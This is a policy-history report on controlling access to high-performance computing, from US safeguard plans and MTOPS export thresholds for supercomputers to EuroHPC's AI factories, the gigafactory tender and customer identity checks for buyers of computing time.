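India accepted much tighter conditions for a single computer. In 1988 it chose a single-processor Cray X-MP/14 for its National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in New Delhi. The centre gives 25 March 1989 as the date of the machine's dedication, and its history of its computers does not mention any American conditions.

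The account of those conditions comes from *Fray over Cray*, a magazine article published seven years later (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). It reports that the United States sold the machine grudgingly, under strict conditions, and kept it under "direct US security" until 1994, and that Washington had blocked the use of Crays in space and nuclear research. The article doesn't explain who the guards were or what they checked, and it quotes no sale agreement. The purchase is well documented, but the evidence for the guard is a later, though plausible, recollection.

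If the guards did check what the machine was computing, their task was unusually easy. A weather centre runs much the same forecasting programs every day, so a nuclear calculation would have stood out to anyone who understood the workload. A shared facility with hundreds of research projects has no such routine to compare a suspicious program with.

Martin and Raghuram say that Indian institutions built their own supercomputers because of the American restrictions. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, and a defence research group built machines for strategic work. Two civilian institutes followed. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a government-backed society, had sold 30 of its PARAM computers by 1996, four of them abroad. But one scientist in their article dates the programmes at the nuclear laboratory and one of the civilian institutes to about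 ten years earlier, before the Cray arrived, so the guard in New Delhi can't be the reason they began. Earlier refusals might be, and the conditions on the Cray gave India a reason to continue.

The quality of the Indian machines is less certain. Engineers adapted some of the weather centre's programs to three of them. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version but by then worked for the company that sold Crays, said that it was inexact and unreliable. Vijay Bhatkar, who ran the PARAM programme and had just as much interest in the answer, said that it had met the benchmarks even though the software was written for a Cray. The nuclear laboratory itself planned to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs, because its own computers would have needed modification. The purpose limit had therefore delayed the laboratory's access to American machines and encouraged it to learn to build its own, which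 no guard could inspect.

The distrust remained after the guards had gone. When the United States relaxed its embargo and Cray returned to the Indian market, Bhatkar suspected that the Americans now wanted to stop an Indian industry from developing. His former colleague C. K. Raju feared that Indian laboratories would neglect their own machines once they had Crays, and that the United States would then refuse to sell them the next model.

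## Supercomputer safeguard plans and speed thresholds, 1990 to 2006

In the years after India bought its Cray, the US Commerce Department wrote standard conditions for exported supercomputers, set out in a security safeguard plan that the buyer signed. A speed threshold determined which computers needed an export licence, and most licences for sensitive countries came with a plan. The plan is the closest thing to an existing set of rules for a computer that outsiders want to police, and it covers much of what people now propose for AI computing.

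### The clauses

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, gives the standard text for a safeguard plan on its page *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, in a version from 2006 or later. The text was meant for "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, where American officials saw a risk of weapons proliferation or of diversion.

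The buyer promises to use the computer only for activities that the bureau has approved. The plan also lists forbidden uses: work on nuclear explosives, on missiles or drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and on plants that make chemical or biological weapons. It also forbids work on nuclear fuel facilities in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The buyer needs the exporting government's permission to do national security work, and the bureau's permission to resell, move or upgrade the machine. Like CERN's treaty, the plan lists the permitted work, so an inspector who finds an activity outside that list doesn't have to prove that it is a weapons project.

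The buyer's security staff must decide whether each user is acceptable, given the approved uses. They supervise new accounts, change passwords often and at unpredictable intervals, and can refuse a password to anyone. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria may not have physical or computational access unless the US government agrees beforehand.

Under the plan, computational access includes creating, loading or executing a program, as well as administering the system. It excludes retrieving stored data and entering transactions into an approved program, such as a bank's. The nationality rule is lighter for commercial buyers, who only have to keep the nationals it covers from programming the machine themselves.

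This definition would work quite well for some of what an AI facility does. Training or adapting a model is clearly computational access, while querying a finished model through a fixed interface resembles a banking transaction. But downloading a file of weights is retrieval of stored data, so the clause would not cover the third route of proliferation.

Remote computational access needs separate approval, and once it is approved the buyer must keep an audit trail of every user. Security staff must monitor the system round the clock, inspect programs "as necessary" and remove any that break the licence. The computer's software must limit usage, detect break-in attempts and record what each user did. The buyer must keep the logs for at least two years and report security breaches to the exporter immediately. US officials may inspect at short notice to analyse the programs, check current and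 archived logs, and verify the users.

Inspection, like the screening that American officials considered in the 1980s, depends on somebody who can recognise a weapons calculation, and here that person works for the buyer. If the buyer's government wants the calculation done, daily inspection offers little protection, and the safeguard depends on visits by outsiders.

### Whose signature

About 90% of licences for Tier 3 countries carried the standard safeguard plan, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* (about 2004). Most commercial buyers only had to certify the plan themselves. Military bodies, universities and buyers of especially fast machines usually also needed certification from their own government. In those cases, the buyer took the signed plan to an agency in its own country, which certified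 it and gave it to the US embassy. The American exporter could help arrange this but could not handle the document.

If users at a remote site could run any program they liked, the bureau might ask for an addendum for that site, normally signed by someone responsible for it. A company whose remote staff ran only fixed business software needed only one safeguard plan.

A shared facility would be the difficult case because nearly all its users are remote and write their own programs. With users at a hundred institutes, it might need a hundred signatures. Collecting them would be tedious but feasible, and CERN already holds each institution responsible for its own people. The supplier state would then know whom to blame for misuse, but the signatures would not help it detect misuse.

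### Nobody read the logs

The safeguard plan gave American officials the right to inspect the machine at short notice. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, Commerce Department officials said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for checking compliance with the plans.

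A 1997 law required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above a certain speed after its delivery to a Tier 3 country. GAO found that these visits established where a computer was but not how it was used. Confirming the location was useful because it showed that nobody had diverted the machine. But officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told the auditors that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing, and the visitors had no computer training. Experts could have learned more from the machine's internal data, but that would have been expensive and much more intrusive.

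Some governments also kept the inspectors out. Britain, France and Germany did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. China refused all visits until June 1998, when it agreed to allow some. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, cites a Commerce official's testimony in January 2002 that the backlog was about 700 inspections. Some of those computers were by then too slow to matter, but the official also said that the Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced machines with possible military uses.

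The officials responsible hardly tried inspecting logs, so the record is not evidence that log inspection fails. Their experience shows that a right to inspect can go unused when the inspecting agency has few specialists and another party can be held responsible. At a shared facility, resident staff from the member states would make this less likely.

### Foreign users at the weapons laboratories

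In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox to investigate the transfer of American technology to China. The committee's declassified report, published in May 1999, called the June 1998 inspection agreement wholly inadequate. China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries do the checking, and would allow no check more than six months after a computer arrived. The two sides had completed one check by November 1998.

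The committee also looked at the supercomputers in US nuclear weapons laboratories. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign visitor as an export, known as a "deemed export". The committee read this to mean that a laboratory needed a licence before a Chinese scientist could use, even over the internet, a computer too fast to sell to China without one. Commerce officials could not recall any applications from the weapons laboratories. The laboratories did not rate their computers in the unit the export rules used, and one fairly modest machine that foreigners worked on was well above the limit.

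Five universities worked with the laboratories on nuclear simulation. The committee said this gave hundreds of research students and staff access to the laboratories' computers, and that up to half of them were foreign nationals. It worried especially about Chinese students. Those who were permanent residents counted as Americans under export law, so they could use the machines freely and later return to China. The committee argued that without an effective audit of the programs, the laboratories could not rule out that Chinese intelligence was using their computers to design weapons.

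The committee gave no public example of a Chinese user doing so. Its legal argument is also open to question, because the rule covers the release of technology or source code, and a person who runs a program on a computer doesn't necessarily learn how the computer works. Whether remote use counts as an export would matter a great deal to a shared facility with American chips. The committee also made the wider judgement that China was almost certain to use American computers for nuclear weapons work. This is hard to test because, as the committee admitted, little was known about how China used them.

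McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the report as important "if controversial". The Clinton administration accepted that sales to China should be for commercial use and that American officials needed to see how the computers were used. It objected to the committee's inspection demands, saying that no country would accept visits without notice and that visiting every site regardless of the buyer's business or earlier checks would be wasteful. It seems right to weigh the second objection against the backlog of 2002, when inspectors still had to account for obsolete machines.

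The committee reviewed some technical safeguards that American developers had been working on in 1994:

- an operating system that would run only programs approved in advance
- a sealed recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that would keep a permanent log
- software that would stop the computer unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed times
- auditing tools that would search huge activity logs for suspicious patterns

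None of these methods had proved cheap, sensitive enough and hard to evade all at once. The list of approved programs suited weather centres and banks better than research facilities, where users change their code constantly. The committee considered the auditing tools more promising, and the tools would have dealt with the shortage of people to read logs.

Other specialists had suggested tagging exported equipment with a device that would report its position, and perhaps its activity, by satellite. Officials later told congressional auditors that such a device would need the user's cooperation, that an unsupervised user could tamper with it, and that it still could not tell one application from another. Much of the current debate about verifying AI chips concerns similar problems.

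### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

For the first seven years of their supercomputer agreement, the United States and Japan controlled about ten of the fastest computers by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Each computer's MTOPS figure came from a formula based on its design, so nobody had to run a test. Manufacturers' computers exceeded each threshold within a few years, and the government raised it.

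| Date | Speed above which the strict controls applied |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | Tier 3: 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | Tier 3: 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | Tier 3: 85,000 MTOPS |
| March 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS, under a new formula |

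The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS in 2004. That was at least thirty times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1991.

Computer makers pushed for these increases. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, regards the Clinton administration's early decisions as victories for the promoters of trade. An industry association complained that buyers could fit faster processors to mid-range workstations and turn them into supercomputers, like "a Lego set". Stephen Bryen, who had defended the access ban at the Pentagon in the 1980s, called looser controls a "prescription for proliferation". Both had a point, because if machines were that easy to upgrade, their speed when sold was a poor guide to their eventual speed. That is a reason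 to worry about the sale as well as a reason to stop regulating it.

The January 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers based on factors such as their proliferation record, export controls and relations with the United States. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to Tier 2, which included much of Latin America and Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. For Tier 3, the threshold depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military, and the exporter had to find out which. Exports to Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, were practically banned.

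GAO reports that the number of licences Commerce approved fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sent 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Officials and manufacturers told the auditors that companies lacked the information to tell civilian buyers from military ones, especially in China. Some companies' records did not identify the buyer, and one firm listed the purpose of several computers as "resale".

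In one case where the screening failed, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally supplying 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The US government wanted the computers back but, after two years of talks, settled for having them moved to a commercial computing centre in the same closed town. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the number of computers as 16.

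In the other case, a Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer that went to an institute in Changsha, in southern China. The dealer said it understood the institute to be educational. An American official asked the embassy in Beijing about it, and the buyer turned out to have military ties. Sun got the computer back in November 1997. The embassy inquiry revealed more about the buyer than the seller's paperwork had, which suggests that identity checks work better when someone with access to government information takes part. Congress drew the same conclusion that month and required exporters to notify Commerce before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, giving the government ten days to object.

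### A floor and a ceiling for the threshold

The 1996 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study that Commerce and the Pentagon had commissioned. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argue that controls on computers make sense only under three conditions. Some important military problems must need fast computers, and some hostile countries must be capable of working on those problems, or there is no reason for a policy. The computers must also have features that make control possible, or the policy cannot be carried out.

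The study used the third condition to set a floor, the speed below which controls would be futile. It considered a computer's size, the number sold, the number of dealers handling it and how easily an owner could add processors. A room-sized machine that the maker installs for a few dozen customers is easy to track, unlike a cabinet that dealers sell by the thousand. The study allowed at most two years from a product's launch for its market to mature, after which control would be lost. It put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and projected that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

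The slowest important military applications above the floor set the ceiling, since a higher threshold would leave the computers they needed uncontrolled. The study found that a group of research and development uses started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. A government could therefore choose any threshold from roughly 5,000 to 7,000, depending on how cautious it was. But the study forecast that the floor would overtake the first group within about two years, so it recommended a review at least every twelve months. It also suggested that most military applications were already possible on computers nobody could control, or soon would be.

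The administration set the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the range. It set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, which was below the floor, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that figure.

GAO found no empirical evidence for the study's claim that computers below the floor were uncontrollable. The study called the cost of control intolerable without estimating it, and its figures for the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. It also omitted a requested assessment of what countries such as China could do with fast computers. The study's principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. The administration had not made its own assessment of the threat either.

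The auditors also objected that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions, because American firms dominated the market and Japan and Germany had similar controls. Commerce answered that "foreign availability" was an outdated Cold War idea in a world of open markets. The two sides disagreed partly because GAO counted what a rival manufacturer would sell, while Goodman and his colleagues also counted American machines that would leak through dealers and second-hand sales. GAO was right that nobody had measured how many machines leaked this way.

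The method is still better than choosing a round number, because it forces a government to say which uses it wants to prevent and whether it can prevent them. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer applied it again in 1998 in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, and concluded that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. They found plenty of military applications, but few that were extremely important, within a hostile country's reach and dependent on computers that anyone could still control.

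In a 1998 study that GAO cites, the Energy Department found that personal computers were adequate for the simple designs a new nuclear state could produce. Supercomputers would help China most, since it had less test data than Russia and would need simulation if all nuclear testing stopped. A speed threshold could therefore slow a country's efforts to refine an existing arsenal, but it could hardly prevent a country from building its first bomb.

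### Clusters and the formula of 2006

The 1995 Stanford report gave little attention to clusters, groups of ordinary computers linked to work on one problem, though it called for further study. In April 1998, staff at Los Alamos built a cluster in four days from 70 processors and other standard parts. It cost $150,000 and was rated at almost 38,000 MTOPS, more than five times the limit for civilian buyers in China.

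By 2000, GAO had come to believe that the threshold could no longer work. Its *Export Controls* (2000) found that clusters of freely available components had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for Tier 3 countries had just risen to 28,000. A research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, had built a cluster. GAO called the control system "ineffective" because it licensed single machines and could not stop a country from linking many that needed no licence.

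Los Alamos officials told the auditors that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Programs tuned for a Cray might reach 80% to 90% of its theoretical speed, while programs on machines with many standard processors typically reached 10% to 20%. On those figures, a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS would deliver 7,000 to 14,000, and a Cray-type machine rated at 28,000 would deliver more than 22,000. So for some military problems, a licensed Cray-type machine was still better than an improvised cluster. But a government that could wait longer for results, or had good programmers, could do a great deal without a licence.

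MTOPS could not capture this difference. Specialists told GAO that the measure depended too much on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how fast data moved between processors and memory. Commerce's advisers considered counting processors instead, but computer engineers could not agree on what a processor was. GAO recommended that a panel of experts examine the whole system. Commerce and the Pentagon said they were already studying the matter but produced no documents to show it.

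President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls, but the law required him to keep them. The Bush administration raised the limit again. In December 2003, it exempted computers up to 190,000 MTOPS from licensing, except for exports to embargoed and sanctioned countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003).

The new formula came in April 2006, after 40 states had agreed on it in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to COCOM. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that MTOPS treated cheap clusters and special-order supercomputers too much alike. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in a classic Cray, and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraFLOPS ("tera"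 means a trillion).

At the new limit of 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above a peak of about 0.83 teraFLOPS (0.75 divided by 0.9), but a cluster of ordinary processors could reach 2.5 teraFLOPS without one. The bureau chose the limit partly because of clusters that China had already built. In effect, it applied the Stanford argument about controllability with a better measure, dropping controls on machines that anyone could assemble and keeping them on machines that only a few firms could make.

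The safeguard plan requirement outlasted all these thresholds. As of August 2026, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* of the US export regulations still required a signed plan with any application to send a high-performance computer, or parts to upgrade one already there, to a Tier 3 country, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. The 2006 rule removed the plan's clauses from the regulations and referred exporters to a sample on the bureau's website. The supplement's next two paragraphs, which cover AI chips, call for a purchase order and the chips' total processing performance, but not for information about who will be allowed to run programs on them.

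## Shared supercomputers in Europe, 2010 to 2026

European governments have pooled their supercomputers and written their own rules for users, whereas the American safeguard plans covered machines that other countries had bought. The European governments began in 2010 by lending time on national machines, then bought machines together, and are now choosing companies to build AI sites several times the size of JUPITER.

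### From lent time to joint ownership

In 2010 a group of European states founded PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, as an association in Brussels. Germany, France, Italy and Spain each promised time on their national supercomputers, and scientists elsewhere in Europe could apply for it. Panels of scientists picked the best proposals. PRACE owned no supercomputers, so each host centre still decided how to issue accounts and secure its machine. The arrangement was financially weak because a few countries paid for machines that many used, and the fastest machines were becoming too expensive for any one country.

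The EU set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 to buy supercomputers jointly. According to EU Monitor, a website on EU law-making, its original mission was to develop and maintain an integrated supercomputing infrastructure for the Union. It now operates under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the European Union, 2021), which the Council amended in January 2026. EuroHPC owns the largest machines, including JUPITER, and co-owns smaller ones with their host countries. Each machine is at a national centre, whose staff run it under an agreement with EuroHPC. EuroHPC JU's (2022) draft agreement for mid-range machines has separate clauses on security and on the allocation of computing time.

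The partners divide the computing time according to what they paid. EuroHPC allocates 35% of the time on the smaller machines and up to 50% on the larger ones through its own calls for proposals, according to *Gain access to European supercomputers including Karolina*, an announcement by IT4Innovations, the Czech centre that hosts Karolina. The host country, or the group of countries that paid for the machine with it, allocates the rest under its own rules. EuroHPC's checks therefore cover at most about half of the work on a machine. A government could keep a project away from its partners' reviewers by running it in the national share.

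### From proposal to account

EuroHPC decides eligibility by location. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, researchers from universities, institutes, public authorities and companies can apply if they are in an EU country or a country associated with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, two EU funding programmes. A researcher of any nationality at a Belgian university therefore qualifies. The American officials who wanted to ban Soviet-bloc visitors in 1985 would have decided by nationality instead.

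Eligible proposals go to the Access Resource Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers. EuroHPC JU describes its criteria as scientific and technical excellence. Successful projects file progress reports and a final report, so a group that used its computing time for something else would have to explain why. Reviews can take six months for traditional supercomputing projects but take about one month for scientific AI projects. Small AI companies have a separate, free route, which can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share. The faster routes suit start-ups that cannot wait six months, but they give reviewers less time to ask what a model is for.

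The host centre then opens the account. IZUM's *EuroHPC Access* describes this process for Vega, a supercomputer in Slovenia. After a proposal passes technical review, the applicant returns a data protection form and sends the centre the public half of an SSH key, which staff copy to the server that manages identities. The user keeps the private half, and anyone who holds it can log in.

By this point several people have looked at where the applicant works, whether the science is good and whether the program suits the machine. They have learned much less about who controls a company, or whether the program that eventually runs is the one in the proposal. This review is adequate for a climate simulation but weak as a know-your-customer check for frontier AI. Like CERN's, it would miss a genuine scientist with secret instructions from a government.

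EuroHPC has also become less strict about limiting its machines to civilian use. In 2021 its policy was to sell commercial time only for civilian applications, and to exclude countries and people under an EU embargo. But slides by Datsikas (2025) list defence among the sectors for EuroHPC's AI factories, alongside health, climate and farming. Since January 2026 the law has included "security-use needs" among those that EuroHPC's technologies should serve. CERN can reject all military work outright, but a EuroHPC operator now has to decide which defence work is acceptable, and the customer may be one of the governments that paid for the machine.

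### Foreign users in Japan and the United States

Some national centres treat computing time as a possible export. Osaka University warns applicants that a foreigner's use of its supercomputer may fall under Japan's export-control law. If a Japanese user applies on the foreigner's behalf, the person responsible for the account must handle the application under that law. Anyone who provides restricted technology abroad without permission from the minister of economy, trade and industry risks criminal or administrative penalties, as does their employer. CERN's team leaders also vouch for newcomers, but they risk less than the Japanese sponsor.

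The US Energy Department, whose laboratories run some of the world's fastest research machines, requires a laboratory to approve and record each foreign national's access, including remote log-ins as well as visits. Nationals of countries that the department considers sensitive go through counter-intelligence checks, and those from countries that the United States lists as state sponsors of terrorism need approval from headquarters.

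The American procedure reveals the most about the person but is slow. A multinational facility could hardly use it on citizens of its member states, who would object to being examined by another member's intelligence service, but it could use something similar for everyone else. The Japanese approach would be easier to share because each member could apply its own export law to the users it sponsors, but the controls would vary as much as those laws do.

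### Stolen log-ins in May 2020

In May 2020 intruders broke into academic supercomputers in several European countries. Centres in Germany, Britain and Switzerland took machines offline, and ARCHER, then Britain's national research supercomputer, was unavailable for more than a week. The intruders had stolen users' log-in credentials. Researchers often hold accounts at several centres and connect from one to another, so a break-in at one centre could give intruders access to others. The intruders mined cryptocurrency on some machines, but their purpose on others remained unclear.

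The accounts belonged to real scientists with approved projects, so better vetting would not have helped. A second log-in factor, such as a one-time code, would have made the stolen credentials much less useful, and several centres have since introduced one. Each centre could close only its own accounts and had to warn the others, as on CERN's grid.

A thief with a stolen log-in at a frontier facility would struggle to hide a training run of several weeks, but copying a model is quicker. A one-terabyte file of weights takes little more than two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, less time than the centres took to discover and report the intrusions of 2020. Limiting downloads would therefore protect the weights better than monitoring computing time.

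### Buying time at sites that companies own

EuroHPC's AI factories combine supercomputers with support staff for AI developers. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 of them, plus 13 "antennas", or partner centres. Some of the partners are outside the EU, in countries such as Norway, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and the United Kingdom. The gigafactories are meant to be much larger. Regulation 2026/150, which the Council adopted on 16 January 2026, provides their legal framework. EuroHPC published the call for tenders on 30 July.

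The call is for up to seven sites in two sizes. The deadlines below come from EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), and the other figures come from its *Tender Specifications* (2026). Chip numbers are in H100 equivalents.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
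| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

A medium site could thus open with about as many chips as JUPITER already has. All seven sites together, at their minimum full size, would have 600,000 chips, a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 alone. But a customer using all 100,000 chips at one large site could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about three months, assuming the same fraction of peak speed as for JUPITER.

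The expansion depends on money the EU does not yet have. The EU could contribute €5 billion, but only €1 billion is available under the current budget, and the rest requires agreement on the budget for 2028 to 2034. National governments must at least match the EU's payments. Stan puts the whole programme at about €30 billion, with €20 billion from private investors.

All bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 5 November, EuroHPC announced on its call page that it was extending the deadline for the medium sites to give governments time to complete their national budget procedures. The deadline for the large sites has passed. Before the extension, the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform expected awards around the start of 2027 (*EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*). Winners then have up to 18 months to open their sites, and the Commission's target is mid-2028, according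 to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

Under the regulation, public bodies could support a site in two ways. They could pay part of the cost of the computing equipment, in which case EuroHPC would own the corresponding part for at least five years. Or they could promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. The July call uses the second method. The EU's purchase may not exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and payments begin only when the site opens and continue for five years. The companies raise the money, build the site and own it.

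Buying computing time in advance protects taxpayers if a site is never finished, but it gives public bodies less control over who uses the machine. EuroHPC can refuse a user at JUPITER because it owns the machine, whereas at a gigafactory the public bodies are large customers whose powers come from EU law and a contract.

Those powers belong mainly to a public governance body at each site, with members from the European Commission and the countries that provide public funding. The companies need its approval before they change the site's ultimate ownership, move critical assets out of the EU or significantly alter the site's purpose. They also need it for access agreements with non-EU organisations that "might raise concerns" about the EU's strategic interests or security.

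When EuroHPC's Governing Board decides on matters concerning a site's public governance body, the national votes are also in proportion to each country's contribution to that site, and a decision needs at least 75% of all votes. If the EU holds half the votes, as it does in the board's other gigafactory decisions, a country that supplied more than half of the national money could block a decision alone. That country will often be the host, so smaller contributors worried about what the host is doing may be unable to overrule it.

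Computing time at the sites would also be proportional to contributions, according to a plan in leaked documents that Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI industrial facilities envisage treating compute access as currency*.

### Who may build a gigafactory

Each bid must have a coordinator, a company or public body under EU control that leads the project. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), adopted as Regulation 2026/150, draws on EU anti-money-laundering law to define control. EU officials trace ownership through every layer to the ultimate owners. They also look for special voting rights, influence over the board, and commercial or financial ties that give an outsider decisive influence. Their finding is normally valid for 36 months, and the company must report any change of control immediately. EuroHPC may have to end the contract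 if an ineligible country gains control of the company.

The specifications allow other members of a consortium to come from 64 countries and territories, 37 of them outside the EU, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Brazil, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. India, which American export rules placed in Tier 3 in the 1990s, is also on the list, while China and Russia are not. A country can qualify through membership of the OECD, association with EU programmes, a digital partnership with the EU, or Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply. The list could still change before the deadline for bids. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) presents the opening to foreign firms as a way to attract capital.

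Governments had strengthened the safeguards on foreign members while negotiating the regulation, according to a note from the Council of the European Union (2025). The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) and a partner organisation wanted stricter safeguards, and asked EuroHPC in a letter to reject any consortium in which large non-European cloud companies held a dominant or controlling position. The rule on the coordinator partly meets this request, but it does not stop those companies from becoming the main customers.

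### Who may use one

A site that costs at least €4 billion to €5 billion needs customers besides governments. The specifications allow a "global user base", and large foreign cloud companies can be "anchor customers", which commit to buying capacity early. They can operate their part of the site autonomously and resell its capacity to their own users. The requirements on European control and on keeping data in the EU may not apply to the services they sell.

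Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a European digital policy group, argues that the customers best able to make the sites profitable are likely to be the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. A defender of the tender could answer that a half-empty site would do even less for European independence, and that bidders must plan to broaden their customer base over time. For non-proliferation, an anchor customer's nationality is secondary, since an American cloud company may screen its users more thoroughly than a new European operator does. Resellers are a harder problem because they put another layer between the operator and the person running the job.

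EuroHPC JU has tried to close this gap. Every site must have a "robust screening mechanism" for access requests, and the duty to screen and supervise end users covers the whole site "without exception", including capacity that an anchor customer manages. An operator therefore can't use the reseller's contract as an excuse, but it may still have to rely on the reseller's records, since the reseller issues the accounts and knows who pays the bills.

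The specifications leave bidders to propose how the screening will work. EuroHPC's evaluators score the proposal under a criterion for service quality and security, which is worth 15 of the 100 points in the technical evaluation. That criterion also covers user support, cybersecurity and staff qualifications, so a bid with mediocre screening could make up the points elsewhere. EU officials will examine the coordinator's owners using a fixed method that lists specific forms of control, but the only standard for screening users is that it be "robust". It would be fairly simple to require the same ownership check for any customer that wants a large block of chips.

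Foreign users face another test, because the regulation requires the agreement for each site to apply the same eligibility conditions to non-EU users as to foreign members of a consortium. A cooperation agreement with a country outside the EU can settle both questions for companies controlled by that country. Read strictly, these conditions allow a much narrower group than a global user base, and the contracts will have to reconcile the two. The contracts will also have to settle who decides that an access agreement "might raise concerns". If the operator alone decides, the public governance body will see only the cases that the operator, a company with chips to sell, chooses to send it. The body will also monitor the types of users on the site and how the operator screens them, but it can only suggest improvements to the screening.

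### Logs, training runs and open models

The sections of the specifications on security, user access and minimum requirements do not require anyone to report a training run, however large, or require the operator to find out what a job computes. The framework contract that each winner signs may add such duties. The sites must comply with the EU's AI Act, but that law puts the duty to notify on a model's developer, not on the computing centre.

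The rules on logs mainly govern where they are kept. The operator must store and process operational data, metadata and logs inside the EU, under the jurisdiction of a member state, and protect them from unauthorised foreign access. Log inspections by US officials, as in the old safeguard plans, would be hard to reconcile with these rules, even though bids also earn points for complying with export controls. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure hardware for the sites. If the US government asked to see the logs, an operator might have to choose between receiving its next delivery of chips and keeping its contract with EuroHPC.

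Two other provisions would reveal some large runs. Governments that want to train a large model on their share can ask for an undivided block of chips, and the operator must try to provide it. The request reveals the run's size and timing in advance, but no similar provision applies to a company that rents its own block. The host must also send EuroHPC's board an audit report by 31 January each year, with data on use of the EU's share in the previous financial year. A run that began in January could be finished and its weights copied a year before the report arrived.

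EuroHPC JU allows sensitive work at the gigafactories, such as defence-related research and simulations of critical infrastructure, and requires stronger cybersecurity and physical protection for it. Sites do not have to handle formally classified data. These measures protect a defence project from outsiders, but they give the other contributing countries no information about what the project is doing, and strict isolation could make it harder for them to find out.

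The regulation also lets the EU give free time at its AI factories and gigafactories to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". The developers must make these models widely available to European public authorities, scientists and businesses. A competition with similar aims already uses EuroHPC's existing machines. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* offers up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year. Entrants must be under EU control, comply with the AI Act and commit to broad community access to their models.

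At the same sustained speed as before, 2.5% of JUPITER alone would provide about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, more than the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The competition checks who controls the developer, but not who uses the published model.

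## Identity checks for buyers of computing time, 2021 to 2026

The EU's tender for its gigafactories requires "robust" screening of users but leaves bidders to decide what that involves. Most proposals since 2021 for checking who buys computing time borrow from the customer-screening rules that banks have worked out over decades.

### How banks know their customers

When an American bank opens an account for a company, it first has to confirm that the company exists and identify who is acting for it. It then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company, because criminals often hide behind shell companies. Under the usual American test, a beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it.

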